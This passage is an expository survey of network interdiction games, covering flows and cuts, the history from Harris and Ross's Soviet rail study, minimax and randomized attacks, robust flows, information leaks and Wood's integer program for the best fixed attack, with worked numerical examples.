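# Zero-sum network interdiction games: attacking a supply network under a budget, routing flow against the attack, and how the games are solved

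## The network, the two players and the mathematics needed

Network interdiction, a topic in operations research and game theory, concerns attacks on networks that carry things, such as trains on a railway, trucks on roads, water in channels or drugs along smuggling routes. A planner wants to move as much as possible from a starting point to a destination. An attacker wants as little as possible to arrive, but has the means to close or destroy only a few of the links. Papers also call the planner the flow player, operator or defender, and the attacker the interdictor or adversary.

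The attacker need not be an enemy. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, mention water managers trying to hold back floods and health agencies trying to stop an infection from spreading. In both cases the public authority plays the attacker. There may also be no attacker. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2018), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, point out that the same calculation gives the worst damage that a limited number of breakdowns could do, so it tests how robust a network is.

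Stated exactly, the game takes place on a directed graph, which consists of a set V of nodes and a set E of edges. An edge is a one-way link from one node to another (many papers write "arc"). Each edge e has a capacity u(e), the most that can pass along it in a day, say. One node is the source s, where the goods start, and another is the sink t, where they should end up. The planner chooses a flow, which is a number x(e) for every edge, subject to two rules:

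- 0 ≤ x(e) ≤ u(e) on every edge.
- At every node except s and t, the amount coming in equals the amount going out. This rule is flow conservation: goods neither appear nor vanish on the way.

The amount that reaches t is the delivery.

The attacker removes a set R of edges, within a budget. In the simplest version, the attacker may remove any k edges. In the cost version, each edge e has a removal cost c(e), and the total cost of R may be at most B. The two versions are the same if every edge costs 1 and B = k. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, expect the costs to be small whole numbers in military use, such as the one, two or three sorties needed to destroy a bridge. They add that simple changes to the model cover two-way links, partial damage and attacks on nodes.

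In the oldest form of the game, the attacker moves first. The planner sees which edges are gone and sends the largest possible flow through the remaining network, so the attacker looks for the set R of edges whose removal makes that flow as small as possible. Changing the order of moves or adding a deadline for the goods changes the problem, but all versions use the same few pieces of mathematics.

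### Flows, cuts and a five-edge example

An example network has a source s, a sink t, two nodes v and w in between, and five edges. The edge s→v can carry 6 tons a day, s→w 3 tons, v→w 2 tons, v→t 3 tons and w→t 6 tons. The planner can deliver 8 tons a day by using all three paths from s to t, with 3 tons along s→v→t, 3 tons along s→w→t and 2 tons along s→v→w→t. This puts 5 tons on s→v and 5 on w→t, both within capacity, and fills the other three edges. Conservation holds because 5 tons enter v and 3 + 2 leave it, while 3 + 2 tons enter w and 5 leave it.

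To see whether the planner could do better, divide the nodes into two groups, with s in one and t in the other. The edges that lead from the source's group to the sink's group form a cut: take them away and no path is left. The capacity of a cut is the sum of the capacities of its edges. Wollmer (1964), in *Removing Arcs from a Network*, gives the short argument that connects cuts with flows. Every path from source to sink has to use at least one edge of every cut, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut. The five-edge network has four cuts:

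| Nodes on the source's side | Edges in the cut | Capacity | Capacity left without the cut's largest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | s→v, s→w | 9 | 3 |
| s, v | s→w, v→w, v→t | 8 | 5 |
| s, w | s→v, w→t | 12 | 6 |
| s, v, w | v→t, w→t | 9 | 3 |

The smallest cut has capacity 8, and a flow of 8 exists, so that flow is the largest possible. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, which L. R. Ford and D. R. Fulkerson established in the 1950s, the largest flow in any network equals the capacity of its smallest cut. Anyone given a flow and a cut can therefore confirm that the flow is the largest possible by adding up the capacities in the cut and checking that the total equals the flow.

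An attacker with a budget of one edge does best by removing s→v or w→t, either of which leaves the planner 3 tons, as the last column of the table shows. Neither edge belongs to the minimum cut of the intact network. Removing an edge that does (s→w, v→w or v→t) would still let 5 or 6 tons through. The capacity a cut has left after the attack matters more than its capacity before, so a cut with a large total capacity can be the weakest place in the network if much of that capacity is on one edge.

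With a budget of two edges, the attacker removes s→v and s→w, and nothing arrives. Chestnut and Zenklusen observe that, in general, removing all the edges of a cut is optimal if the budget covers them. If every cut costs more than the budget, the cheapest cuts may be unrelated to the best attack. The difficult cases are therefore those in which the attacker can harm the planner but cannot stop the flow.

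### From the Soviet railways to a budgeted attack

The study of maximum flows began with an interdiction problem. In October 1955 the mathematician T. E. Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross wrote a secret report for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The report, *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, was meant to give commanders quick estimates of what various attacks on a rail system would achieve. Specialists at the time treated a railway as a collection of separate through lines. Harris and Ross objected that traffic might still get through by other routes even if an air force cut every one of those lines.

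Harris and Ross treated the railway as a network. Its nodes were operating divisions, the districts that dispatched and serviced the trains, and they estimated how much traffic each division could pass to its neighbours. The network had 44 nodes and 105 links, according to Schrijver's *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012). With the whole network available, 163,000 tons a day could move west into Eastern Europe, and a line on the map labelled "the bottleneck" marked a cut of exactly that capacity. Only 152,000 tons a day could reach destinations in Germany, because the Oder river crossings limited the flow. In another calculation, Harris and Ross put several divisions out of action, chose different starting points and found a maximum of about 103,000 tons. They knew this was the maximum because the flow completely filled four links whose removal would have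 cut off the origins from the destinations.

They found these flows by "flooding", their colleague A. W. Boldyreff's hand method of pushing as much traffic as possible forward from division to division, then taking back whatever gets stuck. Boldyreff said in 1955 that a ten-year-old could learn it in minutes. Schrijver notes that flooding usually worked on railways but was not guaranteed to find a maximum flow, whereas the algorithm that Ford and Fulkerson published in a RAND report in December 1955 always finds one.

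The Pentagon declassified the Harris and Ross report in 1999 at Schrijver's request. Schrijver points out that Harris and Ross were looking for the minimum cut, although Ford and Fulkerson credited them with posing the maximum flow problem. Ford and Fulkerson also recalled that Harris gave them the problem in the spring of 1955, but their own first report on it is dated November 1954.

Harris and Ross gave the attacker no budget. They located the weakest line across the network and worked out the effect of losses they had chosen themselves. Richard Wollmer introduced the search for the best use of limited means. In *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network* (1963), he looked for the one link whose loss does the most damage. This is the link whose loss most reduces the number of trains that can run if the opponent has trains to spare, or forces trains onto the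 longest routes if they are scarce.

A year later Wollmer extended the capacity question to any number n of edges, now for a civilian purpose: measuring how sensitive a road system is to accidents or closures for repairs. Wollmer's algorithm works on planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing edges, provided that no edges cross after adding one edge that runs outward from the source and another from the sink. Every cut in such a network corresponds to a route through a second network, drawn across the first, in which lengths replace capacities. Choosing n edges to remove then amounts to choosing n edges of the second network to shorten to zero so that the shortest route becomes as short as possible, which is an easy problem.

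Most networks are not planar. For the general case, *Deterministic Network Interdiction* (Wood, 1993) shows how to compute the best attack by integer programming and proves that the problem is hard in a precise sense. This section describes the game first, then gives the background needed to understand integer programming and this sense of hardness.

### Zero-sum payoffs, mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

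The payoff of the game is the delivery, which the planner tries to maximize and the attacker tries to minimize. The game is called zero-sum because the planner's score is the delivery and the attacker's score is minus the delivery, so the two always add up to zero.

A pure strategy is a single choice of a flow or a set of edges. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one at random. The following example shows why a player might want to randomize.

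A planner has one truck and two roads. The northern road is good enough for a load of 6 tons, the southern road for only 3. The attacker can block one road, and the truck loses its whole load if it meets the block. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The deliveries are:

| | Attacker blocks north | Attacker blocks south |
|---|---|---|
| Truck goes north | 0 | 6 |
| Truck goes south | 3 | 0 |

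If the planner always takes the same road and the attacker finds out, nothing arrives. If the attacker always blocks the same road and the planner finds out, the attacker's best choice is the north road, and 3 tons arrive by the south. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because in each of the four combinations one player would do better by switching roads.

Suppose the planner sends the truck north with probability p. If the attacker blocks the north, the expected delivery is 3(1 − p) tons. If the attacker blocks the south, it is 6p tons. The planner wants the smaller of these two numbers to be as large as possible, which happens when they are equal. Solving 3(1 − p) = 6p gives p = 1/3, and the planner then expects to deliver 2 tons whatever the attacker does.

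The attacker can make the same calculation. Let q be the probability of blocking the north. A truck that goes north delivers 6(1 − q) tons on average, and a truck that goes south delivers 3q. The two are equal at q = 2/3, where both averages are again 2 tons. The planner can guarantee an average of 2 tons and the attacker can hold the planner to that average, so 2 is the value of the game. The planner uses the worse road twice as often as the better one because the attacker blocks the better road more often.

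The guarantee applies only to the average. On any single day the delivery is 0, 3 or 6 tons, and if both players use these strategies, nothing arrives on four days out of nine.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has such a value. Write f(α, β) for the expected payoff when the attacker uses the mixed strategy α and the planner the mixed strategy β. The minimax theorem is the equation

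max over β of (min over α of f(α, β)) = min over α of (max over β of f(α, β)).

On the left, the planner commits to probabilities first and the attacker replies, while the right side reverses the order. Once both players can randomize, it no longer matters who reveals their probabilities first, as long as the outcomes of the random draws stay hidden.

Flows raise a small technical difficulty because the planner has infinitely many to choose from, such as 2 tons, 2.1 or 2.11. The attacker still has only finitely many sets of edges to choose from, which is enough for a later version of the theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. Bertsimas and colleagues use that version to show that the interdiction game has a value. Flows also have an advantage over trucks because they can be averaged. The planner's dice put 6 tons on the northern road a third of the time and 3 tons on the southern road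 two thirds of the time, an average of 2 tons on each. A planner who could divide the goods and send 2 tons down each road would see exactly 2 tons arrive every day, without using dice.

The truck problem is a small game similar to the one in Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995), which applied mixed strategies to drug smuggling in Latin America and the Caribbean. One smuggler picks a path through a network and one inspector picks an edge to watch. If the smuggler uses that edge, the inspector detects him with a known probability, which may differ from edge to edge. The payoff is the overall probability of detection. A network can have too many paths to list in a table like the one above, but Washburn and Wood showed that ordinary network-flow methods find the best probabilities for both players.

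### Linear programs, duality and integer programs

To solve larger games one needs a method that does by machine what the example did by hand. The standard tool is the linear program, a problem in which one maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are themselves weighted sums. The planner's side of the truck game is a linear program. Let a be the probability of going north, b the probability of going south and z the guaranteed delivery:

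maximize z, subject to z ≤ 3b, z ≤ 6a, a + b = 1, and a, b ≥ 0.

There is one constraint for each thing that the attacker might do. The solution is a = 1/3, b = 2/3, z = 2.

Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each of the original's constraints and one constraint for each of the original's variables. If the original is a maximization, the dual is a minimization, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives an upper limit on the original's value. If the original has an optimal solution, so does the dual, and the two optimal values are equal. This is the duality theorem of linear programming. In the truck game, the dual is the attacker's problem of choosing probabilities for the two blocks to make the planner's best average delivery as small as possible. Solving either program therefore gives both players' strategies, and the minimax theorem for finite games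 follows from duality.

The max-flow min-cut theorem also follows from linear programming duality. Finding a maximum flow is a linear program because capacity limits and conservation are both linear. The dual assigns each edge a nonnegative weight so that the weights along every path from s to t add up to at least 1, and minimizes the sum of weight times capacity. In the five-edge network, the optimal weights are 1 on s→w, v→w and v→t and 0 elsewhere. The weights along each of the three paths then add up to exactly 1. The edges with weight 1 are the minimum cut, and their total capacity is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8.

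An integer program is a linear program in which some variables must take whole values. Finding the best fixed attack requires one because each edge is either removed or kept. Royset and Wood use 1 for a removed edge and 0 for one that stays, following the formulation Wood published in 1993. Without the whole-number rule, the solution may remove half of one bridge and half of another, and rounding it can give a poor plan or exceed the budget. Solvers split the problem into cases, such as keeping or removing a particular bridge, and use linear programs to discard cases that cannot contain the best answer. This is often fast, but in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

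### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and approximation

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat a problem as manageable at large sizes only if such an algorithm can solve it. Maximum flows, minimum cuts and linear programs can all be solved in polynomial time. However, the input size of a linear program includes the number of variables and constraints, so a program with one constraint for every possible attack can be very large and still take too long to solve.

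The number of possible attacks grows quickly with k, the number of links removed. In a network with 105 links, like the one Harris and Ross drew, there are 105 ways to remove one link, about 97 million ways to remove five and about 29 trillion ways to remove ten. A computer testing a million attacks a second would need eleven months to try all the ten-link attacks. Trying every attack takes polynomial time if k stays fixed at 1 or 2 while the network grows, but not if k may grow with the network.

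Some methods are faster than trying every attack, but probably none is fast on every network. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, which consists of the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed "yes" quickly. NP includes thousands of well-studied problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. Finding the best fixed attack is NP-hard. Royset and Wood cite Wood's 1993 result that the problem is "strongly" NP-complete even if all edges cost the same to remove. "Complete" means that the yes-or-no version (can the attacker push the flow below a given level?) is also in NP, and "strongly" means that the problem remains hard when all the numbers in it are small. It may still be possible to solve a particular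 network, even a large one.

When exact answers take too long to compute, an approximation algorithm can still guarantee a result within a known factor of the best. Chestnut and Zenklusen use the standard definition: an algorithm has approximation ratio α if it runs in polynomial time and, on every input, comes within a factor α of the best possible result. A ratio of 2 means that an attack lets through at most twice as much as the best attack would, and that a planner's routing delivers at least half as much as the best routing would. In the five-edge network, the best single removal leaves 3 tons, so an algorithm with ratio 2 might return the attack on v→t, which leaves 5, but never one that leaves more than 6. If the attacker's budget covers a whole cut, the best attack leaves zero, so the algorithm must also find an attack that stops the flow completely.

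## Who moves first and who may randomize

In the problem Wollmer and Wood studied, the attacker removes edges and the planner then routes goods through what is left. Many planners have to choose routes before the attack. A railway publishes its timetable and a shipper books space weeks ahead, so an attacker may know the routes before choosing where to strike. In other cases, neither side knows the other's choice. The amount delivered can differ greatly among these cases, even with the same network and budget.

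### Three versions of the game

To compare the versions, one needs a payoff that makes sense in any order of play. Bertsimas and colleagues define it as follows. The planner commits to a flow x, which reserves an amount x(e) on every edge e. The attacker removes a set R of edges. The planner may then re-route goods, but only within the reserved amounts. The delivery f(R, x) is the largest flow that avoids R and puts at most x(e) on each remaining edge. This gives three problems:

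- **Fixed attack (min-max).** The attacker chooses R, the planner sees it and replies with the best flow. The value is min over R of (max over x of f(R, x)).
- **Planner first (max-min).** The planner commits to x, the attacker sees it and replies with the most damaging set. The value is max over x of (min over R of f(R, x)), and a flow that achieves it is a robust flow. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Stiller (2013), in *Robust and Adaptive Network Flows*, introduced this version.
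- **Randomized attack.** The attacker chooses a probability α(R) for every set R that the budget allows and draws one set. The planner knows the probabilities but not the draw, and commits to a flow. The value is min over α of (max over x of f(α, x)), where f(α, x) is the average of f(R, x) under the probabilities α.

The min-max value is never below the max-min value. Let R* be the best fixed attack and x* a robust flow, and let f(R*, x*) be the delivery when R* is played against x*. This delivery is at least the max-min value, because x* guarantees that much against every attack, and at most the min-max value, because R* limits every flow to that amount. The player who moves second has information that the other lacks, and the gap between the two values is how much a player gains from having it.

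The randomized value cannot exceed the min-max value, because the attacker can put probability 1 on a single set. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that the randomized value equals the max-min value. An attacker who doesn't know the planner's routes but randomizes with the right probabilities therefore does as well on average as one who sees the committed flow and picks the most damaging set.

### Why randomizing is as good as seeing the plan

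The proof is a chain of four equalities. In it, β denotes a probability distribution over finitely many flows, so that the planner can randomize too.

min over α, max over x of f(α, x)
= min over α, max over β of f(α, β)
= max over β, min over α of f(α, β)
= max over β, min over R of f(R, β)
= max over x, min over R of f(R, x).

The first equality holds because the planner gains nothing from randomizing. Suppose the planner tosses a coin to choose between two flows, x and x′. After an attack R, some flow y gets through if the planner used x, and some flow y′ if the planner used x′. If the planner instead commits to the average of x and x′, which is also a permitted flow, then the average of y and y′ avoids R and fits within the averaged reservations. So against every attack, the averaged flow delivers at least as much as the coin toss does on average. In mathematical terms, f is concave in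 x.

The second equality reverses the order of the players, which Wald's minimax theorem allows. The third holds because an attacker who knows β has no reason to randomize. A weighted average of deliveries cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. For the last equality, the planner again replaces the distribution β with its average flow, which leaves the max-min problem.

This result means that a planner who can split goods does not need secrecy, because a robust flow guarantees the value of the game even if the attacker reads the plan. The attacker can publish the probability of each attack but has to hide which attack is drawn.

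### Six roads and three bridges

The first of Bertsimas and colleagues' two example networks shows how much an attacker can gain by randomizing. In a small version, six roads lead from the source s into a town v, each able to carry 1 ton a day. Three bridges of unlimited capacity lead from the town to the sink t. The attacker may remove two edges.

If the planner can see the attack, removing bridges is pointless. Removing two bridges leaves a third, which can carry all 6 tons. Removing one road and one bridge leaves 5 tons. The best fixed attack removes two roads and leaves 4 tons.

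Suppose instead that the attacker removes two of the three bridges, chosen at random, and the planner has to commit before learning which. Each bridge is left standing with probability 1/3. The planner can bring at most 6 tons into town, so at most 2 tons get across on average, however the planner divides the load over the bridges. The planner can also guarantee 2 tons by reserving 2 on each bridge. Losing two bridges then leaves 2 tons, losing one road and one bridge leaves at least 3, and losing two roads leaves 4. So the value of the game is 2 tons, half of what the best fixed attack leaves.

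Attacking a bridge is useless if the planner sees the attack before routing, because the planner then sends everything over the bridge that remains. The bridges become the best targets when the planner has to guess which one will remain.

With K roads, k + 1 bridges and a budget of k edges (and at least as many roads as bridges), the best fixed attack leaves K − k and the randomized attack leaves K/(k + 1). The ratio of the first to the second is (k + 1)(K − k)/K, which approaches k + 1 as the number of roads grows. For k = 2, it is 2 with six roads, 2.9 with sixty and 2.99 with six hundred. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the ratio cannot exceed k + 1 on any network, by comparing both values with a linear program that puts the same cap on the flow of every edge. The example comes arbitrarily close to k + 1, so this bound is tight.

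The bound describes the most extreme networks. In the five-edge network of the previous section, an attacker with a budget of one edge gains nothing by randomizing. The planner can send 8 tons with no more than 5 on any edge, so at least 3 tons arrive whichever edge the attacker removes. The best fixed attack also leaves 3 tons.

### Goods on fixed routes and goods that can be re-routed

In the edge-based model used so far, the planner reserves space on edges and chooses routes after the attack. In the path-based model, the planner assigns an amount of flow to each complete path from s to t, and all the flow on a path is lost if the attacker removes any of its edges. The path-based model suits a sealed container on a through train better than grain that a forwarder can reload at every junction.

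The difference matters when the planner commits first, but not when the planner sees a fixed attack in advance and can route everything around the missing edges. Suppose two roads into a town and two bridges out of it each carry 1 ton, and the attacker removes the first road and the first bridge. The planner loses 1 ton if the goods from the first road were going to use the first bridge, but both tons if they were going to use the second. The amounts on the edges are the same in both cases, so a planner in the path-based model must also decide the pairing. *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (2017) contains a network in which the same edge flow guarantees 1 unit under one division into paths and nothing under another.

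In this model too, an attacker who randomizes does as well as one who sees the plan. The proof is shorter because the surviving amount is the sum of the flows on undamaged paths, so it is linear in x. Matuschke (2025), in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, reaches the same result by showing that the planner's problem is a linear program whose dual is the attacker's problem of choosing the probabilities.

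The second example from Bertsimas and colleagues separates the two models. Take k = 2 and K = 6. Six roads of capacity 1 lead from s to a town v, and two unlimited bridges lead from v to t. There is also a depot w. One edge of capacity 12 runs from s to w, one of capacity 6 from w to v, and an unlimited one from w to t. (The printed description has the edge of capacity 12 running from s to v, a misprint that would leave no way into w.)

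In the edge-based model the planner can reserve all the available space: 6 tons on the roads, 12 from s to w, 6 from w to v, 6 from w straight to t and 6 on each bridge. If the attacker removes the edge from s to w and one bridge, no goods come through the depot, so the other bridge has room for all 6 tons from the roads. The attacker does better to remove the edge from s to w and one road, which leaves 5 tons. No pair of edges does more damage to this plan, and the best fixed attack also leaves 5, so the value is 5 and randomizing does not help.

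In the path-based model, the attacker always removes the edge from s to w, so nothing gets through the depot, and also removes one of the two bridges, chosen at random with equal probability. The planner assigns each ton on the roads to a bridge in advance, so each ton gets across with probability 1/2 and at most 3 tons arrive on average. The planner can guarantee 3 tons by sending 3 from the roads over each bridge and another 3 through the depot directly to t.

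| | Roads and bridges (K = 6, k = 2), either model | Network with the depot, edge-based | Network with the depot, path-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack, planner sees it | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Planner commits first, attacker sees the flow | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Randomized attack, draw hidden | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The general version of the second network has K roads and k bridges, and the edges from s to w and from w to v have capacities kK and K, respectively. The edge-based value is K − k + 1 and the path-based value is K/k, so the ratio of the first to the second is k(K − k + 1)/K, which approaches k as K grows. This ratio is at most k on every network. The bound of k + 1 from the roads and bridges also holds in the path-based model.

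With a budget of one edge, the bound is 1 and the models coincide. The planner loses exactly what the removed edge was carrying (unless some goods were moving in cycles), and space reserved elsewhere does not help. Re-routing within a plan helps only if the attacker can remove two or more edges, because only then can one removal free space for goods displaced by another.

*Rerouting flows when links fail* (Matuschke, McCormick and Oriolo, 2017) uses a different re-routing rule. When an edge fails, the planner can send the interrupted goods onward from the start of that edge, without disturbing the rest of the traffic. All the goods must still reach the sink after any one edge fails, so the planner has to leave enough capacity free beforehand. In the edge-based game, the planner instead accepts some losses and tries to keep them small.

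At the other extreme, the planner in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (2018) pays the network's owner in advance for access, sends the goods without seeing the attack, and cannot re-route them afterwards. Which model fits therefore depends on what the shipper has bought. If one leg of a journey fails, a shipper who has booked only that route loses everything, unless they also hold space on the other legs and can combine them into a new route.

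### Loads that cannot be split

The planner could avoid randomizing only because the average of two flows is also a flow. A single truck cannot take the average of two roads, so the planner with one truck in the previous section had to choose its road at random.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when goods come in whole loads. Suppose four trucks, each carrying 1 ton, enter the town by four roads and must then cross one of three bridges, and the attacker may remove two edges. If the goods could be split freely, the planner would send 4/3 tons over each bridge and be sure of getting 4/3 tons across. With whole trucks, at least one bridge must take two or more. An attacker who knows the plan removes that bridge and the next fullest, so at most 1 ton gets across. If the planner instead picks one bridge at random for two trucks and sends one truck over each of the others, an average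 of 4/3 tons gets across.

The planner's random draw must now be kept as secret as the attacker's, and the same is true of the smuggler's draw in the game Washburn and Wood studied. That game and the robust-flow problem involve similar networks, but the smuggler chooses a probability for each path, while a planner with divisible goods chooses an amount for each path. If the planner splits the goods in proportion to the smuggler's probabilities and the capacities allow it, the average losses are the same, although the smuggler bears all the risk on a single trip.

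### Matching the order of moves to the situation

A model in which the attack is fixed and the operator sees it before replying suits damage that lasts longer than replanning takes. A destroyed railway bridge, for example, may be out of use for months after traffic managers have found the best detour. The model also suits tests of a network against breakdowns if the operator can re-route after each failure. It covers attacks that may fail, too, because the attacker's plan is still fixed even when chance decides the outcome. In *Stochastic Network Interdiction*, Cormican, Morton and Wood (1998) let each attempted removal succeed or fail by chance. The operator then maximizes the flow, so the attacker chooses a plan that minimizes the expected maximum flow.

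The planner moves first when the commitment is slow to change and easy to observe, as with a timetable or a long contract for pipeline capacity. A cautious operator may also choose this version, because a guarantee against every combination of k failures, whether caused by an enemy or by bad luck, requires solving the max-min problem.

Hidden choices are more typical of checkpoints, patrols and inspections, which the attacker can easily move every day. Traffic may have to leave before anyone routing it knows where they are. Holzmann and Smith (2021), in *The Shortest Path Interdiction Problem with Randomized Interdiction Strategies*, study this situation for a traveller who wants the lowest-cost path and an opponent who raises the cost of some links. The traveller knows only the probabilities of the opponent's choices, rather than seeing which links were hit as in the classic problem, and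 takes the path with the lowest expected cost.

One objection to randomized attacks is that real attackers do not keep their secrets. Scouts see the checkpoint, an informer passes on the list of targets, or the planner learns the attacker's habits from earlier attacks. The consequences of a leak depend on whether the planner learns the probabilities or the attack actually drawn.

### When the planner learns the probabilities

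Learning how often the attacker chooses each attack doesn't help the planner, who already knows this in the randomized game. The game is a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. Announcing rock lets the opponent win by playing paper, but a player who announces a one-third chance of each move loses nothing by doing so.

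The same is true of every zero-sum game with mixed strategies. When both players choose at the same time, a careful attacker picks the probabilities that minimize delivery against the planner's best reply. An attacker who has to announce the probabilities faces exactly that reply, so the best probabilities and the value stay the same. Keeping the probabilities secret could help the attacker only if the planner made mistakes. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that simultaneous play, minimax, maximin and commitment are known to agree in finite two-person zero-sum games.

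The attacker can therefore use the same probabilities even in a first attack, before it has a reputation. This matters in practice because commitment models usually rely on reputation. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives this as their standard motivation: a player who acts repeatedly becomes known for choosing actions with certain frequencies.

A planner who has seen only a few attacks has only a rough estimate of their frequencies. This doesn't hurt the attacker in a zero-sum game, because the attacker's best probabilities keep the planner from doing better than the value of the game, whatever the planner believes. It can even help, as in a zero-sum example in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019), where a leader does better against an opponent with a limited number of observations than against one who knows the exact probabilities.

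All this depends on the game being zero-sum. Conitzer, and Korzhyk and colleagues, use the same two-by-two game that is not zero-sum, in which the leader gets 1 if both players move at once, 2 by committing to an action and up to 2.5 by committing to probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues add that the security games used in practice, such as the one behind the system that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, are not zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of the attack or its propaganda value, neither of which enters the defender's payoff. If the attacker in a network game also wants to save resources, who commits first may matter again.

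### When the planner learns the draw

If the follower learns which action was drawn before replying, the leader loses the benefit of randomizing. Conitzer stresses that committing to probabilities differs from drawing an action and then committing to it in public. In the second case the follower replies to the action, so the leader would do at least as well by choosing the best fixed action from the start.

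On the network with six roads and three bridges, an attacker whose draw leaks is even worse off than that. A planner who knows which bridge is still standing sends all 6 tons over it, whereas the open attack on two roads would have left only 4. If the planner learns the draw with probability q before committing, the random attack on the bridges leaves 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q tons on average. It beats the best fixed attack when q is below one half. Above that, the attacker does better by removing two roads, which leaves 4 tons whether or not the planner knows which two.

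Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a general version of this for games that can be written as a table. The leader announces probabilities and draws an action, and the follower receives a distorted signal of that action. Whatever the signal's quality, the value of the game lies between its value when the draw is hidden and the value the leader can secure with a fixed action in full view. Leaks therefore cannot leave an attacker worse off than the best fixed attack would, provided that the attacker knows how reliable the planner's information is and adjusts.

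The adjustment can be a different pattern of randomization. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies a guard who protects two of four targets at random while the opponent finds out whether target 1 is protected. Without the leak, the guard's best average score is 0, which the guard can achieve by protecting targets 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time and targets 3 and 4 together otherwise. With the leak, the same strategy scores −4/3, because the state of target 1 gives away all the others. Keeping each target's chance of protection the same but spreading it over all six pairs of targets raises the score to −8/9. The best strategy scores −1/3 by always protecting target 1, so that the leak reveals nothing, and randomizing only the second target.

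The same idea applies to the bridges, where it is the attacker who hides information. Suppose the planner can check the first bridge before routing the goods. If the attacker removes a random pair, the first bridge is standing a third of the time, and the planner gets 6 tons across it. Otherwise the planner divides the goods between the other two bridges and gets 3 tons across. The average is 4 tons, no better for the attacker than the open attack on two roads. If the attacker instead always removes the first bridge and tosses a coin to choose the second, the planner learns nothing from the check and only 3 tons arrive.

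Randomizing may help an attacker who doesn't know the network well, even if the planner always sees which attack was drawn. Suppose one of two bridges can carry 6 tons and the other nothing, the attacker may remove one, and only the planner knows which bridge works. If the attacker makes a fixed choice, it may be the useless bridge, and 6 tons will get through. Tossing a coin makes the average delivery 3 tons, whichever bridge works. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) treats a large version of this problem. The planner finds the best flow for each attack and each set of capacities, while the attacker does not know how likely the various capacities are and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In the journal version's experiments, randomized attacks could do significantly better than the best fixed ones.

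## Finding the best fixed attack

When the planner can see the damage before routing, the attacker needs the set of edges within budget whose removal leaves the smallest maximum flow. A greedy search can give a poor attack, even on a network with three nodes. It removes the edge whose loss reduces the maximum flow most, recalculates the flow and repeats until the budget runs out.

### Why removing the most damaging edge first can fail

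Suppose goods travel from s to t in two stages. Two edges of capacity 5 lead from s to a middle node m, and four edges with capacities 6, 1, 1 and 1 lead from m to t. The second stage limits the flow to 9 tons. The attacker may remove two edges.

| First removal | Flow left | Best second removal | Flow left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6 | 3 | A 1 | 2 |
| A 5 | 5 | The other 5 | 0 |
| A 1 | 8 | The 6 | 2 |

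The greedy rule removes the 6 first and ends with a flow of 2, while removing both 5s reduces the flow to zero. The greedy result therefore isn't within any fixed factor of the best one. Removing one 5 looks weak because most of the benefit appears only once the other 5 is removed too.

Within a single cut, the greedy rule works well because the best k edges to remove are the k largest. In the example, it chooses the wrong cut. Chestnut and Zenklusen credit Cynthia Phillips with observing that there is always a best attack whose edges all lie in one cut. This is because the network that remains after any attack has a minimum cut, and restoring the removed edges that don't cross it leaves its capacity unchanged, so the flow cannot rise.

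The attacker therefore has to choose a cut and then the edges to remove within it. If the edges have different removal costs, choosing them is a knapsack problem, which means picking the items with the largest total value (capacity) whose total weight (cost) stays within a limit. Knapsack problems are NP-hard in general but manageable when the costs are small whole numbers. Choosing the cut is harder, because a network with n nodes besides s and t has 2ⁿ ways to divide them between the two sides.

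### Wood's integer program

The integer program from *Deterministic network interdiction* optimizes both choices at once without listing the cuts. Royset and Wood derive it using only the max-flow problem and its dual. Let r(e) be 1 if the attacker removes edge e and 0 otherwise.

1. For given removals, the planner maximizes the delivery, subject to flow conservation and 0 ≤ x(e) ≤ u(e)(1 − r(e)). The last condition sets the capacity of a removed edge to zero.
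2. The same problem can keep the original capacities, 0 ≤ x(e) ≤ u(e), if the planner instead maximizes the delivery minus the sum of r(e)x(e). Goods may now cross a removed edge, but each ton that does so takes a ton off the score, so the planner gains nothing by it.
3. The dual of this second version has a label p(i) for each node, with p(s) = 0 and p(t) = 1, and a number y(e) ≥ 0 for each edge. It minimizes the sum of u(e)y(e), subject to y(e) + r(e) ≥ p(j) − p(i) for every edge e from i to j.
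4. The attacker wants to minimize too, so the choice of r can join the dual in a single minimization.

The result is:

minimize Σ u(e)y(e)
subject to y(e) + r(e) ≥ p(j) − p(i) for every edge e from i to j,
Σ c(e)r(e) ≤ B,
p(s) = 0, p(t) = 1, and every variable equal to 0 or 1.

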